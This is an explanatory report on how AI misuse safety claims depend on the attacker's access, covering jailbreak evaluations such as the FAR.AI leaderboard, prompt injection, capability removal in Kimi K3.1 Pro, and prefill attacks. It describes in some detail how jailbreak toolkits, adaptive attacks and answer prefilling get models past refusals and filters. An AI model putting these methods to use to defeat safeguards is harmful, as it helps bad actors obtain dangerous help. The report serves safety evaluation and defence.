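# Stating attacker access in AI safety claims and evaluations

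## What a safety claim assumes about the attacker

A safety claim states that an AI model, or a system built around one, will not cause or enable a named harm beyond a stated level. Many of these claims concern misuse. Suppose a company claims that its public chatbot, which runs on the company's own computers, refuses to help with weapons. Someone who types a plain request for a nerve agent recipe will probably get a refusal. Someone who spends a month rewording the request may get an answer, and a thief who copies the model and retrains it to comply is even more likely to get one. Whether the claim is true depends on which of these people it covers.

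Nobody can test the claim properly until the company describes the attacker. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that, without such a description, a proposed defence for an image-recognition system is often "either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable". The claim about the chatbot could have either problem. One person with the model's files and some time to retrain it can refute the claim if it covers every conceivable attacker, but no result can refute it if the company may decide afterwards which attackers count.

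A safety claim that doesn't describe the attacker is missing a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goal, access, knowledge, skill and effort. This report puts access first because it determines which of the company's protections the attacker has to face.

### From prompts to weights

An access level is what the attacker can read, control or change in the model and the system around it. Prompt access, at the low end, means the attacker can send inputs and read outputs, as any user of a chat website does. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it is meant to refuse. A universal jailbreak works on most requests in a domain, so the attacker does not have to find a new one for each request.

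Software developers usually reach a hosted model through an API, an interface that lets their programs send it requests and gives them more control than a chat window does. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, an API reference page for its Claude models, lists controls such as a system prompt (standing instructions about the model's goal or role), the tools the model may use, and the full record of earlier turns, including the model's own. For some models it also lists prefill, which lets the developer write the start of an answer that the model then continues. An API may also show token probabilities, the likelihoods that a model assigns to each candidate for the next piece of text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) treats attackers who see these probabilities separately from those who see only the finished text, because the probabilities can guide a search for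 better attacks.

Hosts can add or withdraw these options. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, both models reject prefill. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers not to request token probabilities while a model's reasoning is switched on, and reasoning can't be switched off on GPT-6 Astra. Developers also have less control over the message history than before. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check that stops them from changing the earlier part of a conversation while keeping the model's recorded reasoning in it. The check is meant to hinder rivals who train their own models on Claude's reasoning. On Claude Fable 5.1 it applies only to accounts opened on or after August 31, 2026, so a customer's access depends on when they signed up. On Fable 5.2 it applies to everyone. A claim about "API users" therefore needs a model name and a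 date.

A fine-tuning API gives more access. It trains a hosted model on a customer's data and lets the customer use the result without handing over the model itself. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new users on May 7, 2026, and will stop accepting new training jobs altogether on January 6, 2027. Customers can keep using the models they have already tuned until OpenAI retires the base models. Google Cloud offers fine-tuning for some Gemini models, as described in *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, and AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, lists several of Amazon's Nova models among those its customers can train.

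Activation access is the ability to read or alter the numbers a model computes internally as it runs. Someone with this access can directly examine or change the process that produces a refusal, while a prompt writer can only try to influence it through the input. Full weights access means having the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, through either open release or theft. The holder can run, retrain, inspect and copy the model indefinitely, without the developer being able to observe it.

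Much of the literature uses a coarser scale borrowed from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send queries and see outputs, grey-box access as a limited view of the model's inner workings, and white-box access as full access to the system, including fine-tuning. It adds a "de facto white-box" level, at which a user can indirectly run any process on the model but cannot copy its parameters. The scale is convenient but fits commercial services poorly. For example, a fine-tuning customer can change the weights, which is a white-box power on this scale, but may be unable to see any of the model's inner workings.

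### Which protections the attacker still meets

A model-level safeguard is trained into the weights, so every copy of the model has it. The usual example is refusal of harmful requests. A system-level safeguard is one that the host runs around the model, such as filters on requests and answers, account monitoring, and bans. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards of this kind. AWS, which resells the model, warns customers that a block can come before the model starts or partway through an answer. Anthropic may pass a blocked request to another of its models. A host can also change a filter or replace the model after someone finds a jailbreak.

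| Access level | Who has it in practice | Trained refusals | Filters, monitoring and bans | Later patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Anyone with an account on a chat service | In place | In place | Reach all users |
| Other API controls | Developers with an API account; the options vary by model and account | In place, but the attacker controls more of the text the model reads | In place | Reach all users |
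| Fine-tuning API | Customers of hosts that sell training | The customer's training may weaken them | In place if the host applies them to tuned models; the host can also screen training data | The host can change its filters or withdraw a tuned model |
| Activation access | The developer's staff, researchers by special arrangement, and anyone who holds the weights | The attacker may be able to suppress them | The host can log and cut off access while the model runs on its machines | The host can apply them while it controls the model |
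| Full weights | Anyone, if the developer releases them; otherwise some staff, or a thief | The attacker can try to train them away | None, unless the attacker chooses to run them | None; an existing copy stays as it was |

The largest drop is in the bottom row, where the attacker has a private copy of the model. In the rows above, the host still runs the model and can monitor its use, refuse requests or switch it off. An attacker with a private copy faces only the safeguards trained into the weights, and can work on those without limit. If a company reports a low rate of harmful answers for its chatbot, that rate may be mostly due to filters, in which case it is weak evidence about how a stolen copy would behave.

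### What access leaves out

Two attackers with identical chat accounts can differ in skill, money, available time and knowledge of the filter, including whether they know it exists. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) separates an attacker's knowledge, capabilities and goal. Knowledge includes what the attacker can see, and capabilities are what the attacker can alter. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts computing effort as a separate item. The schemes divide these attributes differently, which is one more reason to state a safety claim's assumptions explicitly.

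The attacker's ability to adapt matters most when interpreting test results. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and adjusts the attack to it. Many tests instead use a fixed list of old jailbreaks, but a defence can block all of them and still be vulnerable to a small variation. Carlini and colleagues consider success against an attacker unaware of the defence a bare minimum that "in no way suggests" the defence will withstand further attacks.

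How much effort to assume from an attacker is harder to settle. Nasr and colleagues give their attacker a large amount of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours is far less secure than a good cipher, which would take more computation to break than current technology can deliver. That is the right standard for a scientific claim about a defence. A company protecting a chatbot might reasonably settle for less, because a safeguard that takes several weeks to break will deter some attackers and give the company time to notice others, but the company should then include that length of time in its claim.

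Attackers can also make up for missing access with effort. Carlini and colleagues point to attacks on image classifiers that used repeated queries to recover information the defence had hidden from direct inspection. A limit on access may therefore be weaker than it looks if the number of queries is unlimited.

### The complete form of a claim

A claim about misuse takes the form "no attacker with access A and effort B achieves harmful outcome H with probability above p". For a chatbot, using invented figures, the claim might be that no attacker who can only send prompts and who spends at most 200 hours and $10,000 obtains working instructions for a nerve agent with probability above 1 per cent. The claim also needs to cover the attacker's knowledge and skill. The cautious choice is to assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence and is as skilled as anyone alive, and to state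 any weaker assumption.

The probability p in a safety claim has to refer to the attacker's whole effort, not to a single attempt. If a single attempt works one time in a thousand and the attacker can make a thousand independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. A test result of one failure per thousand prompts is therefore very different from a p of one in a thousand.

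The attack success rate, which most tests report, is also different from p. It is the share of harmful requests on which an attack obtains real help. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, warns that such rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and cannot be compared directly across threat models. For example, a system with a 5 per cent rate against people typing prompts is very different from one with the same rate against people who retrain the model.

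Let S(A, B) be the set of everything an attacker with access A and effort B could do, and let R(A, B) be the highest probability of obtaining H that any member of the set achieves. The claim is then R(A, B) ≤ p. Carlini and colleagues define the robustness of an image classifier similarly. For each image, they take the worst result over all altered versions within a fixed distance of the original, then average these worst results across the images.

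Now take a weaker attacker, with access A′ and effort B′, whose every option is also open to the stronger one. In symbols, S(A′, B′) is contained in S(A, B). The best choice from a smaller set cannot beat the best choice from a larger set that includes it, so

R(A′, B′) ≤ R(A, B).

Suppose a safety claim says that an attacker with a given level of access succeeds with probability at most p. A stronger attacker can do everything a weaker one can, so if the claim holds for the stronger attacker, it also holds for the weaker one. For the same reason, if a weak attacker can succeed with probability above p, the claim is false for every stronger attacker too.

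Neither inference holds in reverse. A chatbot may resist every prompt but fail after an hour of fine-tuning, and that failure would not disprove the claim about prompts. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to respect this distinction when they attack one another's defences. An attack outside the stated threat model may be valuable because it can show that the defence has limited practical use, but it "is not a break of the defense".

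These inferences rank attackers, not particular attacks. A tester who holds the weights, tries one sophisticated method and fails has shown only that this method failed, and someone typing by hand may still succeed. Nasr and colleagues found that attacks which follow a language model's gradients (the measure of how each small change to the input shifts the output) are still unreliable, and they generally recommend methods that work on the text directly. Any test samples only a few members of S(A, B), so the best result it finds is a lower limit on R. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) explain in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender must show that no method works, because an attacker needs only one that does.

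Random testing is particularly weak evidence that a system is safe against an adversary. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random trials have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of catching the failure, but an adversary searches for it deliberately.

### Where the levels do not line up

The proof above assumes that one attacker's options include all of the other's, which is not always true of the access levels. A thief with the chatbot's weights escapes the filters, monitoring and bans, but loses any later improvements and the search engine and other tools that the host connects to the model. The thief also has to find computers to run it, and one with a small budget could be unable to run a very large model. Some harms may be easier to cause with the stolen copy and others through the hosted service, so proving a claim for one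 attacker does not prove it for the other.

At the middle levels of access, someone who can change a model may not be able to read its activations, or the reverse. A fine-tuning customer can make lasting changes to the model's behaviour without seeing its activations, while a researcher with permission to read activations may have no permission to change anything.

If a safety claim is about the model alone, access to the full weights includes all the other levels of access, because someone with the weights and enough hardware can send prompts, write the start of an answer, retrain the model and read its activations. If the claim is about the whole system, stolen weights give the thief all the other levels only in combination with an ordinary account with the host. That combination should be considered separately, because an attacker could practise unmonitored on the private copy before approaching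 the hosted one. A company that relies on both filters and trained refusals needs at least two claims, one for attackers who go through its service and one for attackers who do not.

### Where the habit comes from

Cryptographers have long stated what they assume about attackers. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second was that a cipher should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Only the key, which the users can easily change, has to stay secret. Later cryptographers also sorted attacks by what the codebreaker has access to, from intercepted messages alone up to the ability to have messages of their choice enciphered.

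Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning by allowing a defender to keep something secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. The wording of a chatbot's filter meets the replacement condition, since the host can rewrite it overnight. It meets the extraction condition less well, because every blocked request reveals something about what the filter blocks. Model weights fail the replacement condition once somebody has copied them, because the company cannot recall the old model even if it trains a new one.

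Researchers working on image classifiers learned the same lesson. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but which makes a classifier give the wrong label. The standard way to find one is to use the classifier's gradient to change an image step by step until the classifier makes a mistake. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the classifier. Seven relied on making the gradient useless, through randomness or through operations that have no proper gradient, so the standard attacks failed even though adversarial examples still existed.

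The three researchers built attacks that worked around the missing gradients while keeping to the threat model stated in each paper. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Accuracy under attack fell to between 0 and 9 per cent for the six and to 55 per cent for the seventh. Some of the six were tested without an extra layer of protection that their designers had proposed adding. Of the two defences that did not rely on missing gradients, one kept 47 per cent accuracy and the other 15 per cent. The defence that kept 47 per cent trained the classifier on adversarial examples. Its protection was far from perfect, but Athalye and colleagues found nothing that invalidated its designers' claims about the attacker they had specified.

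One of the warning signs they list follows from the inequality above. An attacker with full access can do everything an attacker with only queries can do. If a paper reports a higher score for the query-only attack, its full-access test must have been poor.

Seven years later, much the same thing happened with language models. Nasr and colleagues, a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had tested against a weaker attacker than a reader would have assumed. When the group adapted its attacks to each defence, it achieved success rates above 90 per cent against most of them. Two defences that use the prompt to keep the model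 on its user's task had let through as little as 1 per cent of a fixed set of attacks, and an adaptive search raised that to more than 95 per cent. The group also ran a competition with over 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario they tried.

### Where developers publish their claims

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe the model, its tests and its safeguards. A system card does the same but gives more attention to the product around the model, including its filters and tools. Developers do not always distinguish the two terms. Either card may report that a chatbot refused 99 per cent of harmful requests. To make that a complete claim, a reader has to find out who made the requests, what they controlled, how long they tried and whether the filters were running.

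A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system's risk is acceptable in a given setting. The threat model belongs among those assumptions. If the argument assumes that nobody outside the company has the weights and they are then stolen, a reader can trace which conclusions are no longer supported. If a card gives only the refusal rate, a reader can't tell from it how the theft affects the safety claim. Outside testers' results also depend on their access, and Casper and colleagues conclude that readers cannot properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had and which methods they used.

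## Attackers who only send prompts: the AI Security Leaderboard

Most people who try to misuse a commercial AI model can only send it prompts. In July 2026 FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit in California, compared how well four models resist such people: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which reports the results, defines the attacker by a set of tools and measures effort in dollars, so its findings are unusually close to the complete form of a safety claim.

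### The attacker's tools

The attacker has 67 jailbreak techniques. Timm and colleagues adapted most of them from papers, code repositories and online forums, and added a few of their own. Their software combines several techniques into a fixed attack with a slot for the harmful request. More than 100 million combinations are possible. FAR.AI drew 1,000 of them at random. An experienced tester chose another 500 based on what tends to work, without tailoring them to any model.

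The attacker reaches each model through its developer's API, with the developer's filters running. Timm and colleagues list five parts of the input that an attack can alter: the system prompt, the record of earlier turns (including invented answers attributed to the model), the user's message, the tool definitions and results, and follow-up messages. Someone using a chat website normally controls only the user's message and the follow-ups. But elsewhere in the report, they say they delivered each attack as "a single user message", sometimes with follow-ups. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, and the difference determines whether any chat user could repeat the attacks or only someone with an API account.

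The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical questions that outside experts had reviewed, and half stated a harmful purpose openly. FAR.AI first tried every attack on 8 requests per domain. If an attack worked on at least half of them, FAR.AI tried it on 24 new requests, and if it worked on half of those, on all 72. An attack counted as universal in a domain if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75 per cent).

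An AI grader decided whether each answer was compliant, relevant and detailed enough to count. It did not check whether the instructions were correct, so the test counts a specific answer to a dangerous question as harm, even though such an answer falls short of a working weapon. Jailbreaks can also make a model less accurate. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, the notes to a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, cites one experiment in which accuracy fell by up to 92 per cent, and newer work from Anthropic in which recent models lost almost no accuracy.

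### What the test found

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average API cost per find, random attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | No finds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | No finds |

The counts include any attack that was universal in at least one domain. When an expert rather than a random search chose the techniques, the share of universal attacks rose from 6.3 to 77 per cent on Grok and from 1.8 to 46 per cent on Gemini. The expert and the random search had the same access and the same 67 techniques, so a claim that specifies only the access would not account for most of this difference.

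In the full report, no attack was universal in biology against any of the four models. This contradicts FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which says $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked "across every domain we tested".

The biology result needs some caution because the grader missed many successful jailbreaks. FAR.AI staff labelled 600 answers by hand and found that the grader had wrongly counted only 2.3 per cent of the harmless answers as jailbreaks but had missed 23.6 per cent of the real jailbreaks. In biology it missed a third. If it missed a third of the successes for every biology attack, an attack that worked on all 72 requests would score about 48, short of the 54 it needed. The misses can't be that uniform, since the same grader counted ten universal biology jailbreaks against the older Grok 4.3. The APIs for Grok and Gemini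 also blocked more than 80 per cent of the plain biology requests before the model began to answer, which is separate evidence of strong protection in biology.

The two strongest models' zeros are less likely to be due to jailbreaks the grader missed. FAR.AI's staff also checked 100 answers from each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no real jailbreaks after a second review.

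### From zero successes to a price

The $58 and $278 are FAR.AI's spending on API calls divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which implies totals of roughly $3,650 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and ten variations on one idea are less useful than ten different ideas. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues therefore estimate the cost of finding the first jailbreak.

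They imagine an attacker who takes combinations in random order, tries each on 8 requests and drops it unless at least half succeed. The attacker tests the survivors on 103 requests in total, which is enough to distinguish a success rate of 85 per cent from one of 75 per cent with reasonable reliability, and stops at the first that passes. The expected cost is

cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N ÷ W) × D.

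Here c is the average price of one attempt, s is the share of combinations that survive the first 8 requests, N is the number of combinations in the sample, W is the number of those expected to pass both stages, and D is a correction of at least 1 for near-duplicates. As an invented example, if c is 10 cents, s is 5 per cent, N is 1,000, W is 20 and D is 1.5, the attacker makes an average of 12.75 attempts per combination and works through 50 combinations. After the correction for near-duplicates, the cost is about $96.

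Based on FAR.AI's data, the estimated cost of finding a first jailbreak outside biology ranges from $102 to $206 for Grok and from $307 to $581 for Gemini. The choice of method affects which domain looks weakest. FAR.AI's launch post gives $24 as the price of a cyber jailbreak for Grok, and cyber is Grok's cheapest domain when spending is divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Measured by the cost of a first jailbreak, cyber is the most expensive of Grok's four vulnerable domains, at $206.

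For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, W is zero and the formula would divide by zero. Timm and colleagues replace it with about 3, a standard statistical shortcut called the rule of three. Suppose a share r of all combinations are universal jailbreaks. The chance that 1,000 random draws contain none of them is

(1 − r)^1000.

The probability of a zero result falls to 5 per cent when the true share, r, is about 0.3 per cent, and is lower still for any higher share. At or below 0.3 per cent, an attacker drawing at random would need at least 334 combinations on average to find one that works. FAR.AI puts the cost of that search at $14,200.

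Timm and colleagues write that an attacker "will have to spend at least" this much, but the calculation gives a lower bound on the average, and a lucky attacker could spend far less. If exactly 0.3 per cent of combinations work, an attacker has about a 26 per cent chance of finding one within the first 100 tries. Zero finds in 1,000 draws is also compatible with 300,000 working attacks, which is 0.3 per cent of 100 million combinations.

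The bound applies only to random draws from this toolkit. The expert's 500 choices failed, which is encouraging, but they were not a random sample, so they give no comparable bound for skilled attackers. The bound also doesn't cover attacks that fall short of universal. An attack that worked on 50 of the 72 requests in a domain would count as a failure, although it might well get answers to the few questions a particular attacker cares about. The formula also leaves out wages, the cost of building the toolkit and the cost of replacing banned accounts.

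The $14,200 figure is difficult to reproduce. Timm and colleagues give it for every model and domain with no finds, including Grok and Gemini in biology, even though their formula uses each model's price per attempt. FAR.AI made at least 40,000 random attempts on Gemini for its $5,000, or at most 12.5 cents each. At that price, trying 334 combinations on 8 requests each would cost about $330 before correcting for duplicates. To reach $14,200 without the correction, each attempt would have to cost about $5.30. The figure is therefore safer to read as a rough common ceiling than as the price of breaking a particular model. The ranking does not depend on it, because the difference between 63 finds and none is large at any price.

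### "Held against every attack we ran"

FAR.AI's launch post says that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held against every attack we ran". The words "we ran" limit the claim to FAR.AI's 1,500 fixed attacks, which excluded any method that studies the model's replies and adjusts the next attempt. Timm and colleagues explain that such methods are affordable for a handful of requests but not for a test of this size. They add that these methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The exclusion therefore probably matters most for the two models that scored zero.

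Other evidence suggests it matters a great deal. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested failed against attacks adapted to them. Gleave himself estimates, according to The Cognitive Revolution, that a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Xander Davies, whose team at the UK AI Security Institute tests safeguards with the leading developers, similarly reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the team found jailbreaks in every frontier model it tested, though with far more effort than before. That talk dates from around the release of GPT-5, so it can't settle the question for Fable 5.

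Five days after the leaderboard's launch, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers' safeguards "are not robust" and that researchers consistently get around them. Gleave's two positions are compatible because they concern different attackers. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol stopped an attacker who runs a ready-made toolkit without adapting to the replies, while the researchers can keep adjusting their attacks for as long as they like.

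Each kind of access that FAR.AI left out narrows the claim further. The attacker could alter five inputs, but the start of the model's answer was not one of them. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that control of those opening words raised compliance on another model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from 0.3 per cent to as much as 99.4 per cent. The attacker also could not fine-tune the models, so "held" applies only to the versions the developers supplied, not to one that a customer has retrained.

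The results are least informative about an attacker who has the weights. When FAR.AI sent its 360 requests to Claude Fable 5 without any jailbreak, Anthropic's API blocked all of them before the model started to answer. These requests therefore didn't test the model's own training, and a thief with a private copy would not face that block. OpenAI's API stopped most of the plain biological and cyber requests to GPT-5.6 Sol but very few of the chemical ones. Something later in the process, probably the model's trained refusals, stopped the rest. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have the same score on the leaderboard, but the score doesn't show how much of either model's protection would remain if its weights were stolen.

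FAR.AI left open-weight models off the first version of the leaderboard while it works out a fair standard for them. According to The Cognitive Revolution's notes, FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break such a model.

### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI responds to these limits by saying that it set out to define a minimum. Alongside the leaderboard it published the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, under which a developer should use reasonable, up-to-date protections so that no known or easily discovered version of these fixed attacks reliably obtains dangerous help. Several developers already use such protections, including filters on requests and answers and monitors that read a model's reasoning, and have described them publicly, so a developer that falls short can't claim that the problem is unsolved. In its launch post, FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor,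 not a clean bill of health", and meeting the standard does not show that a model is secure.

This is a good defence of the results for Grok and Gemini, because a model that such a weak attacker can break is also vulnerable to every stronger one. A pass deserves much less weight, since it rules out only the weakest attackers. The leaderboard obscures this difference by ranking both kinds of result on one scale. FAR.AI's headline claim of a cost difference of "over a hundredfold" compares an observed average of $58 with a statistical bound of $14,200. That bound is between 69 and 139 times the appendix's own estimates for Grok, depending on the domain.

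### Later models

FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard as new models appear. The July results cannot replace tests of those models, because safeguards can change unevenly between versions. Grok 4.5 had none of the ten universal biology jailbreaks that the expert's attacks had found in Grok 4.3, but random search found more universal jailbreaks overall in Grok 4.5 than in Grok 4.3.

Other organisations have tested newer models against attackers with prompt access. In *Toward a safer future* (2026), the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis describes an index, launched on December 1, 2026, that includes a test of whether refusals withstand common adversarial techniques. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a jailbreak succeeds within one attempt, in conversations of one or more turns. For chemical weapons requests, that chance is 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2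 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures can't be placed on FAR.AI's scale, because 1.4 per cent of attempts could succeed against a model that has no universal jailbreak, if the successes were scattered across many different attacks.

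## Attackers who write the start of the answer: Kimi K3.1 Pro

FAR.AI's leaderboard left out models with downloadable weights, and its attacker could not write the start of a model's answer. Both omissions matter for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched in October 2026. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches a model to carry out tasks. Moonshot reported that it scored 65.7 per cent on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4. Customers could use it immediately through Moonshot's apps and API, and Moonshot promised to release the full weights by November 4.

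Moonshot, FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each published results relevant to how far someone could misuse Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the results at first seem to conflict. Moonshot reported that it had weakened the model's hacking ability, FAR.AI found that the model refused almost every direct request for harmful help, and AISI found that it refused nothing.

### Removing a skill

Moonshot said it had reduced the model's offensive cyber capabilities, as Baptista (2026) reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Maier (2026) summarises how in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot had noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training grew, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the skill to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in its reinforcement learning, in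 which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. It removed the security-related data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

In principle, removing a skill from a model protects against more attackers than training it to refuse. A jailbreak can make the model cooperate, but that is of little use if the model lacks the skill. However, an attacker who can retrain the model can teach it the skill again. A safety claim based on removal therefore depends on how much of the skill is gone and how hard it is to restore.

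Moonshot measured how much was gone with an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model gets the program, its source code and a short hint, and succeeds if it can make the program run code of its choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives four scores:

| Model | Share of exploit tasks solved |
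|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Few developers publish a comparison of a model with and without a safeguard, and this one shows a small effect. The version without the cuts gained 57.2 percentage points over Kimi K3, and the cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

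Even that sixth is uncertain. The four scores match 19, 18, 17 and 7 out of 21 to the decimal place, so the test may have had only 21 tasks, though a multiple of 21 would fit as well. If there were 21, the cuts lowered the model's score by two tasks, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

According to Maier, the scores for the two versions of K3.1 Pro count a task as solved if the model manages it within three attempts. An attacker need not stop at three. Suppose, for simplicity, that all tasks are equally hard and all attempts independent. A model that solves 81 per cent of tasks in three attempts then succeeds about 42.5 per cent of the time on each one, and a fourth attempt raises its total to

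1 − 0.575^4 ≈ 89 per cent.

That almost closes the gap with the uncut version. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the gain from a fourth attempt would be smaller, but a safeguard is weak if it only makes an attacker try a few more times.

Moonshot defends the release by saying that it doesn't want open weights to extend the frontier of cyber capability, and that K3.1 Pro is still weaker than closed models that customers have had for at least three months. It also argues that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that few people have searched for security flaws. On Moonshot's own test, the cuts moved the model from above DeepSeek's open-weight rival to below it. That result supports a claim about how much the release adds to what attackers already have, but it doesn't show that the model is bad at hacking, which a reader who saw only that Moonshot had "curbed" the skill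 could easily conclude.

Maier's summary mentions no test of how hard it would be to put the skill back. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model on security exercises like those Moonshot removed. Other researchers have tested whether filtered models resist such retraining, and OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models before release by deliberately retraining them for harm. The uncut version of K3.1 Pro suggests that an attacker would gain roughly 9.5 points, or more with better data than Moonshot's. The released model already solves 81 per cent of the tasks, so many attackers would have no reason to retrain it.

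### Writing the opening

FAR.AI tested whether the model would agree to help. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, published on November 9, reports that prefill raised compliance from 0.3 per cent to as much as 99.4 per cent, the result mentioned in the previous section. FAR.AI used the same short text every time, and it worked in every threat domain they tested, including chemical, biological and cyber attacks. Finding such a text may take some skill, but most attackers would only need to copy it, which takes almost none.

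Prefill works so well because a language model continues from the attacker's text in the same way it continues from its own. The model produces an answer one token, or small piece of text, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the request and the answer so far.

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, explain that safety training often makes words of refusal very likely immediately after a harmful request. An attacker who supplies the opening skips the point at which the model would have refused. A little probability makes the effect clear. Let x be the request, o an opening that goes along with it, and r any other opening. The chance of harmful help is

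P(help | x) = P(o | x) × P(help | x, o) + P(r | x) × P(help | x, r).

The last term is close to zero, because an answer that begins with a refusal rarely goes on to help. Refusal training can therefore succeed by making P(o | x) very small, even if P(help | x, o) stays almost as high as before. If we invent values of 0.3 per cent and 99 per cent for these, the model helps about 0.3 per cent of the time. Prefill replaces P(o | x) with 1, which raises the rate to 99 per cent. FAR.AI's results for Kimi K3.1 Pro are roughly what we would expect if Moonshot's refusal training had worked almost entirely on the opening. A stronger safeguard would also lower P(help | x, o), by teaching the model to break off and refuse after it has apparently begun to comply.

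### Fifty models with and without prefill

Kimi K3.1 Pro is no exception. In February 2026, eight months before the model's launch, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine published a study of prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. It covered 50 open-weight models from six providers. They used 179 clearly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and tried 23 prefill strategies with five variants of each, for 115 attempts per request. Two other AI models graded the answers, and an attempt counted as successful in the main results only if both judged the help substantial.

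The best feature of the design is its control, in which the researchers also sent every request 115 times without prefill. The two attackers therefore made the same number of attempts and differed only in access. Comparing one plain request with 115 prefilled ones would have mixed up the effect of access with the effect of repeated attempts.

Repeating a plain request was enough to get harmful help from some models. For 83 per cent of the requests, an updated version of DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful help at least once in 115 plain attempts, so a refusal rate measured on single attempts would have made it look much safer than it was. Kimi-K2-Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, had one of the two highest refusal rates under plain requests.

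Prefill largely erased these differences. With the single best strategy and five tries per request, the success rate ranged from 74 per cent on GLM-4.7 to more than 90 per cent on several other leading models, including Kimi-K2-Thinking. When the attacker could use all 23 strategies, the rate approached 100 per cent for nearly every model. The main exception was Qwen3-Next Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, but the attacker still succeeded on 75 per cent of requests. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family. None of the 23 strategies was designed for a particular model, and Struppek and colleagues found that tailoring them could raise the success rate further.

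These rates are for an attacker who keeps trying and needs only one successful answer per request. That is a sensible assumption for a model that people can run at home, where nobody counts the attempts. As on FAR.AI's leaderboard, a successful answer did not have to contain instructions that would work.

### Why only a host can remove the option

Anthropic rejects prefill for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as a system-level safeguard. This stops customers from forcing an opening through the API, but someone who stole the weights could still force one. Outsiders also can't infer P(help | x, o) for the models themselves from this safeguard.

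Moonshot could reject prefill on its own API too, but not on a downloaded copy. Whoever runs the copy controls all the text the model receives, including the first words of the answer. The model's download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, has instructions for running it through common software libraries, local programs and outside hosting companies.

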